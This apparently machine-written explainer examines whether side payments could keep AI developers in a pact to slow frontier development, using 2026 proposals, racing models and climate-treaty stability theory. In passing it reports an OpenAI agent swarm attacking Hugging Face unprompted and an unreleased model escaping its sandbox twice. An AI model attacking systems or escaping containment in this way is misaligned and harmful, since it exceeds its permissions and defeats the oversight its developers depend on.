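# Side payments to keep AI developers in a safety pact

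## What is a safety pact between AI developers, and why pay anyone to stay in it?

A safety pact is an agreement among AI developers to limit or slow risky development. Members agree to hold back, which may mean training more slowly, using less computing power for research that makes models more capable, or releasing models later. A developer that holds back gives up a good deal, while much of the benefit goes to others, so a member may do better by leaving while the rest hold back. A side payment, or transfer, is anything of value that a developer receives on condition that it joins or stays in the pact. Economists worked out most of the theory of such payments for climate treaties, where a government that cuts emissions faces a similar problem.

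No group of AI developers has yet signed such a pact. But by December 2026, the heads of four leading developers had said publicly that they favoured a slower pace, and two of those companies had held back some of their work.

### Where the talks stand

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed three steps. Each frontier company (one of the few that train the most capable models) would give a team of outside evaluators the sort of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would also seek terms with authoritarian ones, as far as possible. Amodei gave two reasons for writing in September: AI was speeding up AI development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a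 platform for sharing models, without being asked. He used "pacing" to mean leaving enough time to make models safe, not halting training.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei called some of the coordination in the second "legally challenging", since antitrust law restricts deals between competitors, and said it would need government support. But he did not want companies to wait for Congress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him writing later in the essay that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while legislation is in progress.

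His rivals replied the same day, 12 September, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), posted "Dario is right" after about an hour. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed at half past twelve that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details "need working through". These endorsements are thin. Neither Altman nor Musk adopted the whole plan, and Musk named no policy, as Outlook India observed in *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman did promise that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, he also said that OpenAI need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption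 before acting on safety, and he granted that monitoring and similar measures "have significant costs".

OpenAI had already begun to bear some of those costs. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, after another escape, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models.

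Anthropic has postponed pretraining (the long and expensive first stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wants the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, that it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work with more than a hundred to follow, and that it may extend the delay. Anthropic is also testing a rule under which a newly trained model that advances the frontier may not help with research on more capable successors for 14 days. Smaller research runs are continuing in the meantime. Amodei concedes that these will make up for part of the delay, though not all of it, in notes summarised by UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

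He announced the delay on 30 November together with a plan for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for a law with five elements:

- risk assessments, including before training and before internal use;
- testing and audits, with a public power to block dangerous models;
- embedded evaluators;
- a waiting period, which he puts at 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model may help to build its successor;
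- safety standards that rise with a model's capability.

He still calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but some lawmakers want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

OpenAI answered within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and that a developer prove its safeguards before it passes each threshold. They would set the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the same measure on 22 November, as International Business Times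 Australia reported in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman and Brockman argued that without shared rules cautious developers fall behind, and they described OpenAI's September pause as having come "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains, OpenAI would rely on an agreement between developers, whereas Anthropic would rely on the law.

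### What the developers have agreed, and what they have not

Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to let in embedded evaluators. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has granted the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but is voluntary and has no legal force.

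OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They have not settled its key points, according to Inc. Russia, which cites a report by The Information. Inc. Russia also reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia oppose this kind of regulation because they expect it to protect the market's leaders from competition.

No developer has publicly bound itself to another to train more slowly, use less compute or delay a model. Each company that paused in 2026 made that decision alone and could reverse it alone, so the pauses showed some restraint but did not amount to a pact.

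None of the proposals, as the companies and the press describe them, includes a payment from one developer to another. The closest is the "Demis plan", as Altman called it when he described it to his staff in October. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* broke the story, and Inc. Russia gives the fullest account of the plan. The big laboratories would merge into one body, or work under one, modelled on the physics centre CERN, and that body would supply models to the participating countries. A merged laboratory would presumably share compute and revenue among its parts, but nobody has offered such sharing to a developer as a reward for holding back. The case for and against side payments therefore has to rest on theory and on experience elsewhere.

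Amodei would prefer a statute, which would make payments largely unnecessary wherever it applied, because companies cannot withdraw from a law as they can from an agreement. But Congress has not passed one, President Trump has resisted calls to slow down, and an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that pacing among democracies is limited by their companies' lead over China's. Until a statute passes, a voluntary agreement is the remaining option, and it may be the only one where the statute would not apply.

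### Why restraint is hard to sustain

When a developer holds back, its choice changes what everyone else gains or loses, without any payment between them. Economists call such effects spillovers.

One spillover of a delay is lower risk. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could spread across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. If a six-week delay makes this less likely, Google, Meta, their customers and people who have never used a chatbot all benefit. Anthropic bears the whole cost of the delay but gets only a small part of the benefit. A rival that continues at full speed is free riding, which means it enjoys the safety that others' restraint produces without exercising restraint itself.

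The other spillover is commercial, because a developer that delays a model leaves customers to rivals that do not. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted article that deserves some caution, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The releases show that a rival can keep launching models while another developer holds back. They do not show that Google took business from Anthropic, whose delay affects a model that customers would not have seen for some time anyway. The same article cites Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial", because the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

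Both spillovers reward the developer that stays out, which benefits from the added safety without contributing to it and gains customers as well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. In a petition, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the fact that no laboratory can slow down by itself. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much of the danger a developer expects to bear itself, and models of racing differ on this.

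Restraint also has a private benefit that the comparison leaves out. Amodei says that many recruits have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Other companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks people underestimate it. It probably works better for practices that are easy to copy than for months of delay. He also asks for a law in the same essay.

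### Stability, inside and out

Economists judge when a pact would hold by comparing what each party gets inside it with what it would get outside. S is the set of developers that have joined, and V_i(S) is firm i's payoff when exactly that set has joined. The payoff should count everything the firm cares about, including profit and its own exposure to a catastrophe.

A member's outside option is what it would earn if it left, given how the others would then behave. If the others continue their restraint, the leaver keeps most of the safety and gains customers, but if they give up and race, it may gain very little. The usual definition assumes that the others stay in the pact, though they may change how much restraint they exercise.

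A pact is internally stable when no member would gain by leaving:

V_i(S) ≥ V_i(S without i), for every member i.

It is externally stable when no outsider would gain by joining:

V_j(S) ≥ V_j(S with j), for every outsider j.

In this invented example, developers A, B and C have a pact and D has stayed out. Inside the pact, A earns 30, B earns 20 and C earns 8. If A alone left, it would earn 22; B alone would earn 16 and C alone 12. The pact is not internally stable, because C would earn more by leaving, perhaps because it is a fast follower that depends on winning new customers. The pact is externally stable with respect to D, which earns 15 outside and would earn 11 inside. If A pays C 5 a year for as long as C remains, A keeps 25, which is still more than 22, and C has 13, which is more than 12, so no member wants to leave. The payment works because the three members together earn more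 in the pact (58) than the sum of what each would earn by leaving alone (50), a condition that economists call potential internal stability.

A stable pact is not necessarily a good one. A pact that demands nothing of its members is perfectly stable, because leaving it changes nothing. This may partly explain why developers have found it easier to match each other on evaluators than on speed.

Carraro and Siniscalco modelled governments deciding whether to join an agreement to cut pollution in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (1993). They found that agreements that pass both tests without payments tend to have few members. Barrett found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that a large agreement can hold mainly when it adds little to what countries would have done anyway. The more the members cut, the more a country gains by leaving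 and still benefiting from the others' cuts.

The two inequalities are definitions, so they apply to firms as well as governments. The finding about small agreements is less certain to apply to firms, and what follows is inference from it. Three countries out of nearly two hundred can do little for the climate, but three of the companies at the frontier would be a large part of the industry, so a small pact might be worth having. But climate harm depends on total emissions, so a minor polluter outside a treaty does little damage, whereas a single reckless AI developer could conceivably cause a catastrophe alone. That developer might also have grown by serving customers that the careful ones gave up.

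### What could be paid, and what a payment must do

Payments fall into three groups. Developers could share revenue or profit, or own stakes in one another. They could share the means of building AI, so that a company that holds back gets computing power or the use of a rival's best model. Or they could pledge, through a windfall clause, to give away a share of their profits if those profits become extremely large.

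Any of these payments must at least cover the difference between what a member would earn outside the pact and what it earns inside, which for C in the example was 4. For a real developer the figure could be enormous, because leaving the pact would give it some chance of winning the race outright. Inc. Russia reports that Altman described another scenario to his staff, in which one company grows so strong through self-improving AI that it can cut off everyone else's computing power. A developer that thinks it might become that company will not slow down for a modest payment.

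The recipient must also believe that the payment will arrive. If the payer promises money after a year of restraint, the recipient may end up a year behind with no way to collect. If the money comes at the start, the recipient can spend it on training. A windfall pledge is even harder to rely on, because it comes due only once the developer that made it has become very rich, and perhaps too powerful for anyone to enforce the pledge.

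## When would a pact hold without payments?

Nobody needs to pay developers for restraint they would choose anyway. Whether they would choose it depends on how much safety they would give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a ceiling μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

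Cutting precautions makes a team more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en) for n teams, or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. If μ and enmity (e) both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by sharing technology or merging projects. Shares in one another's profits should work the same way, because a team that owns part of its rival loses less when the rival wins.

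These teams choose their safety level once, so none can respond to what another does. Real developers watch each other for years and can change speed at any time, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government help. Their paper is dated 24 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's first essay.

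At each moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g. Since g is less than 1, a firm at full speed advances faster than the threshold. A firm is pacing when it stays at the threshold by developing at speed g.

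The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate (the hazard) that stays the same or rises as the frontier advances. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firm that is behind adds nothing to the risk, however recklessly it develops.

Before a disaster, a firm earns profit at the rate

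exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability), with α > β > 0.

If time is measured in years, a year at full speed multiplies a firm's profit by e^α and its rival's by e^−β. With α = 0.07 and β = 0.02, the firm gains about 7 per cent and the rival loses about 2 per cent. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. In the model, development is free and spending cannot speed up safety progress.

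Suppose that both firms stand exactly at the threshold, each earning 1 a year. They discount future profit at r = 0.10, the threshold moves at g = 0.4, and the hazard is a constant h whenever the frontier is above it. These numbers are invented. If both firms pace, profits grow by g(α − β) = 0.02 a year without risk, so each firm is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/0.08 = 12.5.

If both race, profits grow by 0.05 a year, but each year brings a chance h of losing everything, and each firm is worth

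1/(r − (α − β) + h) = 1/(0.05 + h).

That is 14.3 at h = 0.02 and 11.1 at h = 0.04. The two values are equal at h = 0.03.

### Racing, pacing, or either

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own part. Fudenberg and Koh first consider strategies that depend only on the current state of the race, and find three regions separated by two boundaries. The lower boundary is at h = (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.03 in the example. They show that this is the point where joint racing and joint pacing are worth the same. The upper boundary is at h = (1 − g)α, which is 0.042 in the example.

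- Below 0.03, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps two firms that start level at the threshold pacing forever.
- Between 0.03 and 0.042, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 0.042, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

If the hazard rises with distance, an "effective hazard" replaces h. This is the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the rising hazard.

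The two boundaries differ because a firm's gain from racing depends on how its rival responds. A firm that races instead of pacing adds 0.6 units of capability a year. If the rival responds by racing too, this raises the firm's profit growth by 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. If the rival would act the same either way, the gain is 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.042. A firm races when the gain exceeds the hazard.

At h = 0.04, whether the pact holds without payments depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If both are pacing and each knows that a departure will set off a race, a firm that leaves gets 11.1 instead of 12.5, so neither leaves. If both are already racing, a firm that slows down alone achieves nothing, because its rival advances the frontier at the same speed and takes some of its customers. A small lead does not solve this problem. In one of the paper's illustrations, which uses different numbers,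 a leader that paces until a racing rival catches up, and then races again, ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced throughout.

At h = 0.04 each firm wants to pace if the other will, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma to which Axios compared the industry. Two such firms do not need payments, only a way to start together and reason to believe that the other will continue. Restraint holds because a firm that leaves the pact ends it. The usual way of calculating a firm's outside option assumes that the others stay, so it would overstate the gain from leaving.

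Laboratory subjects also respond to their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a two-person race in which unsafe development was faster and paid better but raised a player's own chance of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not detectably change how often people played unsafe. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though the statistical support for that was weaker. Both patterns come from exploratory analyses run after the planned hypotheses had failed, and each player risked only their own setback, whereas an AI disaster would hit everyone. Still, if people respond to unsafe choices by making unsafe choices themselves, a race could continue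 even if all of them would rather stop.

Whether a pact holds also depends on where the firms start. If the frontier is already above the threshold, the firms must pause until safety catches up, and their existing models keep generating risk during the pause. In the example with h = 0.04, two level firms prefer to pause only if the wait is shorter than about 2.1 years. If it is longer, they race, even though they would have paced had they started at the threshold. A late pact may therefore require a longer pause than the firms will accept.

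In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits or slows down. Both firms pace only after that. Google's launches during Anthropic's delay could fit this pattern if Google was behind. They would also fit a race that nobody intends to stop, since the two patterns look alike until the follower catches up.

### When progress is hidden

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's speed immediately. In practice, companies use their newest models internally for some time before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability is hidden from the rival and produces neither profit nor risk.

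A firm that breaks the pact can now race for a period L before its rival finds out and starts racing too. By then the cheat has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps for as long as both continue at full speed. A longer lag therefore means a bigger lead and a greater temptation to cheat. In the middle region, when the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, pacing holds only if the lag is no longer than a limit L*. Above the upper boundary, pacing holds for any lag, because the danger itself deters a firm from racing.

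For the example at h = 0.04, with α = 0.07 and β = 0.02, their formula gives a limit of about 21 years, so secrecy hardly matters. But this assumes that a rival's year of progress costs a firm only 2 per cent of its profit. Raising α and β by the same amount makes the firms fiercer competitors without changing the values of joint pacing and joint racing. With α = 0.20 and β = 0.15, the limit falls to 1.4 years. With α = 0.55 and β = 0.50, a rival's year at full speed costs a firm about 39 per cent of its profit, and the limit is a little under five months. Beyond the limit, the firms are in something close to a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if both paced, but each would gain by secretly racing.

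Embedded evaluators could therefore help sustain a pact as well as check a company's safety practices. Fudenberg and Koh point out that an outside body that tracks internal research and reports on it shortens or removes the lag, which makes a pact easier to keep. The evaluators promised by Anthropic and OpenAI could do this only if they are allowed to tell each company what they see at the other, which is a question of audits and law.

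Armstrong and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model move only once. With two teams and μ and e equal to 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds when each team knows its own capability, and stays at two thirds if they also know each other's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners and no later chance to reward the rival for being careful. When firms interact repeatedly, they can use the same information to match each other's restraint.

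Better information does not always help firms that interact repeatedly, either. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models two firms that can never restart development once they stop, and each learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If firms learn of a stop slowly, both may race until disaster. If they learn of it faster, each prefers to stop second and waits for proof that the other has stopped.

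Whether a pact holds also depends on trust. In the July model, a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When this suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, an immediate stop and an endless race are both possible. A modest improvement in detection can then rule out an immediate stop, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof. Stopping becomes worthwhile again only once detection is fast enough.

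The paper opens with an exchange at Davos in January 2026. Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Taken at face value, both men were describing the middle region, where each would stop if the other did. Amodei's doubt was about enforcement, and nobody mentioned compensation.

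### More firms and more resources

The frontier has more than two firms, and the race may get worse as more join. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, when the industry's resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

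They also find a critical market size below which firms expect to gain from reaching AGI, and above which they race even though the expected value of reaching it is negative. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it races, so the firm may as well try to win. A developer that left the race in that position would give up its only chance of compensation for a risk it bears anyway.

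In this model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses once the industry reaches the critical size. According to the University of Chicago, more resources may make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can then spend more on safety as well as on capability. In a crowded industry, a firm given money or compute in return for restraint could spend it on speed and make the race more dangerous, so any such payment would need conditions on its use.

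The study also gives some support to acting without payments. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down in response, and all of them may end up better off. The pauses of 2026 were hardly convincing commitments, however, because each company could reverse its own pause alone.

Theoretical results differ on whether a race with fewer developers is safer. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025), in *Competitively Irresponsible*, found that adding players makes a race less reckless, and that the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. Polborn is also one of the three economists behind the Chicago study, so the difference lies in the assumptions. If the most reckless firm does determine the possible outcomes, paying any other firm would achieve little.

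### Where a payment has work to do

Fudenberg and Koh's model has no payments between firms, so the following is an inference from their results. For two identical firms that can see each other, payments would make almost no difference. Pacing can last if it is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. If it is worth less, the two firms together lose by pacing, and a payment from one to the other does not change their combined loss.

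They prove a stronger version of the second point. Under an extra condition on discounting, which α = 0.07 and β = 0.02 satisfy at h = 0.02, no path of development gives the two firms a larger total than they get when both race. Each firm can also guarantee itself 14.3 by racing. If the firms paced and one paid the other, at least one of them would have less than 14.3 and would leave the pact.

Payments become useful when firms differ. Suppose h = 0.04 and firm B profits more from its own progress (α = 0.09) than firm A does (α = 0.07). Everything else stays the same, including the 1 a year that each firm earns at the start. The table compares this case with the two where the firms are identical. Each cell gives the value of joint pacing, then of joint racing.

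| Situation | Firm A | Firm B | Both together | What the pact needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical firms, h = 0.04 | 12.5 / 11.1 | 12.5 / 11.1 | 25.0 / 22.2 | Coordination |
| B gains more from progress, h = 0.04 | 12.5 / 11.1 | 13.9 / 14.3 | 26.4 / 25.4 | A payment from A to B |
| Identical firms, h = 0.02 | 12.5 / 14.3 | 12.5 / 14.3 | 25.0 / 28.6 | Outside money, or a law |

In the middle row, B would rather race, even though the two firms together would do better by pacing. The pact has a surplus but isn't stable, as with the fast follower C in the earlier example. If A gives B enough of its gain from the pact, both prefer to stay. Working out how much A must give, and what happens with more than two firms, requires further theory.

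When progress can be hidden, two identical firms that are both tempted to cheat cannot pay each other to be honest, because equal payments cancel out. Each could instead put down a deposit and forfeit it to the other if caught racing in secret. This would make cheating less profitable, so the pact could survive a longer delay in detection, but someone would still have to discover the cheating eventually.

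At h = 0.02 the firms prefer to race, despite an 18 per cent chance of disaster within ten years, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account. The people who would bear those losses, or governments on their behalf, could pay the firms to pace, which would take at least 1.8 per firm, nearly two years of current profit. They could also pass a law, as Amodei prefers, or fund safety research. If the threshold moved at 0.6 instead of 0.4, joint pacing would be worth 14.3, the same as racing, and at any faster speed the firms would choose to pace without payment. The model takes the speed of safety as given, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of raising it.

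Payments can also fund a deal that doesn't reduce risk, in which one firm pays the other to stop and then races on alone. With α = 0.10, β = 0.05 and h = 0.04, each firm's progress does more damage to the other. Two firms that pace are still worth 25 together, but if one stops for good and the other races on, they are worth about 30, so the racer can afford to pay its rival to agree. The frontier would then move as fast as in an open race and carry the same risk, so a side payment makes the world safer only if the firm that pays also holds back.

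## How large must the payments be, and who pays whom?

In the unequal pair, firm B would rather race and firm A would rather pace, so A has to give B part of its own gain from the pact. Economists who study climate treaties have a rule for such payments, which is to give each member what it would earn by leaving and then divide whatever is left. Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, proved the rule for a wide class of problems, including some between firms. They had applied it to climate treaties with Carlo Carraro in 2006. McGinty (2007), in *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations*, and Weikard (2009), in *Cartel Stability under an Optimal Sharing Rule*, arrived at closely related schemes.

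B would earn 0.4 more in a race, so it needs at least that much to stay in the pact, and A can afford to pay up to 1.4. If they divide the surplus of 1.0 equally, A pays B about 0.9, or about eleven months of A's current profit.

### A pact that pays its own way

In the notation of the stability tests, some division of the members' total keeps all of them in the pact if, and only if,

ΣV_i(S) ≥ ΣV_i(S without i),

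where V_i(S without i) is again firm i's outside option and Σ means adding up over all the members. This is potential internal stability.

Proving one direction takes only addition. If every member is content to stay, each receives at least its outside option, so the total must be at least the sum of the outside options. For the other direction, suppose the inequality holds. The surplus of the pact,

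σ(S) = ΣV_i(S) − ΣV_i(S without i),

is then zero or more, and the members can give each firm

V_i(S without i) + w_i × σ(S),

where the weights w_i are zero or more and add up to 1. These amounts add up to exactly what the members earn together, so the pact needs no money from anyone else. No member receives less than it would get by leaving.

The weights affect how much each member gains from the pact, but not whether it stays. Members can split the surplus equally or by bargaining power, and McGinty proposes splitting it by each country's ratio of benefits to costs. Firms can therefore disagree about what is fair without breaking up the pact, as long as they disagree only about the surplus.

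The table shows payoffs, in billions of dollars, for an invented pact between a leader, a middle firm and a laggard. The last two columns are based on an equal split of the surplus.

| Firm | In the pact | If it alone leaves | Difference | After payments | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 110 | −10 | 111.67 | receives 11.67 |
| Middle firm | 60 | 50 | +10 | 51.67 | pays 8.33 |
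| Laggard | 20 | 15 | +5 | 16.67 | pays 3.33 |
| Together | 180 | 175 | +5 | 180 | 0 |

Without payments, the leader leaves the pact. It needs at least 10 to stay, and the other two members can spare at most 15 together. Any total payment from 10 to 15 therefore keeps all three in, as long as neither payer gives more than it can spare. The members settle the exact amount by bargaining. Even the smallest sufficient payment is twice the pact's surplus of 5.

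Here the weaker firms pay the strongest one, which many people would find unfair. But payments depend only on who would gain by leaving the pact. In the first example, with developers A, B and C, that was the fast follower C, and a richer member paid it. A front-runner that thinks it can win the race outright also expects to gain by leaving, so weaker firms pay it to stay.

### When the members cannot cover the cost

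Now suppose that the laggard could earn 30 by staying outside a pact between the other two, perhaps because it would pick up the customers they turn away. The outside options now add up to 190, but the three firms still earn only 180 together, so no division of the 180 can give every firm as much as its outside option. The leader and the laggard each need 10 more to match their outside options, and the middle firm has only 10 to spare.

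Someone else has to put in the missing 10. The outside money could go to the leader while the middle firm pays the laggard, or the reverse, for the same total. At exactly 10 every member is indifferent between staying and leaving, so a cautious funder would add a margin. The money must also depend on membership. If the laggard received 10 whether or not it stayed, its outside option would rise to 40 and the gap would still be 10.

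A penalty can replace the side payment. If a government fined the laggard 10 for leaving the pact, the value of leaving would fall from 30 to 20 and the gap would close.

Governments, foundations or insurers might pay, but they can free ride too. If twenty governments each gained 2 from the pact, a payment of 10 would be well below their combined gain of 40, but none of them would pay it alone. *Supporting Environmental Agreements under Asymmetry and MPR* describes one way to organise such funding for climate treaties. Some countries choose to become supporters, and an international agency proposes a transfer, which the supporters accept or refuse. The remaining countries then decide whether to join the treaty. Nobody has proposed a similar agency for AI developers.

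The identical firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model at h = 0.02 were in the same position.

### When an outsider would join

When a pact falls short, a smaller one may still work. Checking which pacts work requires figures for every possible pact. Suppose the leader earns 90, the middle firm 40 and the laggard 10 if all three race. The rest of the table keeps the laggard's outside option at 30.

| Pact | Members together | Their outside options | Surplus | Outsider earns | All three firms |
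|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader and middle firm | 145 | 130 | 15 | 30 | 175 |
| Leader and laggard | 105 | 100 | 5 | 50 | 155 |
| Middle firm and laggard | 55 | 50 | 5 | 110 | 165 |
| All three | 180 | 190 | −10 | none | 180 |

Would the laggard join the leader and the middle firm? An outsider j earns V_j(S) while it stays out. If it joined and then left again, the pact would return to S, so its outside option inside the larger pact is also V_j(S). The scheme therefore gives it

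V_j(S) + w_j × σ(S with j).

The laggard gains by joining only if the larger pact has a surplus and the laggard gets a share. In the table, the larger pact falls short by 10. If the three firms split that shortfall equally, the laggard would get 26.67 inside the pact and 30 outside, so it stays out. When the laggard's outside option was 15, the larger pact had a surplus of 5, and the laggard would have joined for 16.67.

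This gives the scheme its most attractive property, which is that the best affordable pact is stable. A pact is affordable if its surplus is zero or more. The best one, S*, is the affordable pact in which all the firms, members and outsiders together, earn the most, with ties going to the larger pact. The scheme makes S* internally stable, so no member gains by leaving. No outsider gains by joining either, provided that growth never lowers the combined earnings of the members and the newcomer and never harms the remaining outsiders. If an outsider did gain by joining, the larger pact would have a surplus and so be affordable too. The firms as a whole would earn at least as much in it, so it would be the best affordable pact instead of S*. In the table, S* is the pact between the leader and the middle firm.

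Eyckmans and Finus state this result using only the assumption about outsiders. Their proof, however, infers from the larger pact's surplus that its members earn more than before, which does not follow. Suppose two firms earn 20 as a pact and nothing if all race, while a third earns 1 outside. If the third joins, friction between the firms cuts the total to 10. Any firm that left the three-firm pact would earn 1, so the pact has a surplus of 7 over what its members could earn by leaving. An equal split of that surplus gives the newcomer 3.33 instead of 1, so it joins, although this halves the pact's earnings. Members could prevent this by refusing newcomers, but the usual theory lets anyone join.

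The extra assumption matters more for firms than for governments. Eyckmans and Finus note that agreements on joint research can lose value as they grow, because members who cooperate on research still compete for customers, and cheaper production makes them compete harder. Members of a safety pact would likewise cooperate on the speed of development and compete on everything else. Restraint might soften the competition, but nobody has modelled which effect would be larger.

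Even when the assumptions hold, the best pact may not be the one that forms. In the table, the middle firm and the laggard could form a stable pact while the leader races outside it and earns 110. The leader would not join them, because a pact of all three would not earn enough to keep every firm in. The three firms would then earn 165 in total instead of 175, and the scheme has no way to move them to the better pact. Eyckmans and Finus give an example with four players and five stable pacts, in which the players' total ranges from 5.3 to 13.3. "Best" here means best for the developers, so people who would die in a disaster count only as far as some developer cares about them.

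### What the scheme takes for granted

Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues devised the two stability tests in 1983 for firms that fix prices, and climate economists later borrowed them. The algebra doesn't depend on the players being countries, but some of the assumptions behind it fit governments better than firms.

The standard models, as Finus (2008) describes them in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, assume that players decide once, all at the same time, whether to join a single pact that is open to all. They also assume that members keep their promises and that if one leaves, the others stay. The assumption that players decide only once is the least plausible in a race between companies that can reconsider every month. Weikard and Dellink (2008), in *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations*,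 found that the payment rule is no longer optimal when members can renegotiate.

Payoffs must also be freely transferable between members, which is a strong assumption for AI. Suppose the middle firm's 60 consists of 5 in profit and 55 in the value it puts on avoiding a catastrophe. The pact is worth 10 more to it than leaving, but it cannot pay 8.33 when it has only 5 in cash. It could borrow or sell shares, but only if lenders and investors valued avoiding a catastrophe as highly as it did. A developer that spends more than it earns has this problem however much the pact is worth to it. So the firms that fear a disaster most, and would be most willing to pay for restraint, may not have the money.

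The payments also must not change how anyone behaves, or the payoffs in the table will be wrong. In the climate models, a country that receives money doesn't pollute more as a result. But a leader that receives 11.67 could buy computing power with it, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that extra resources raise the risk in a crowded industry.

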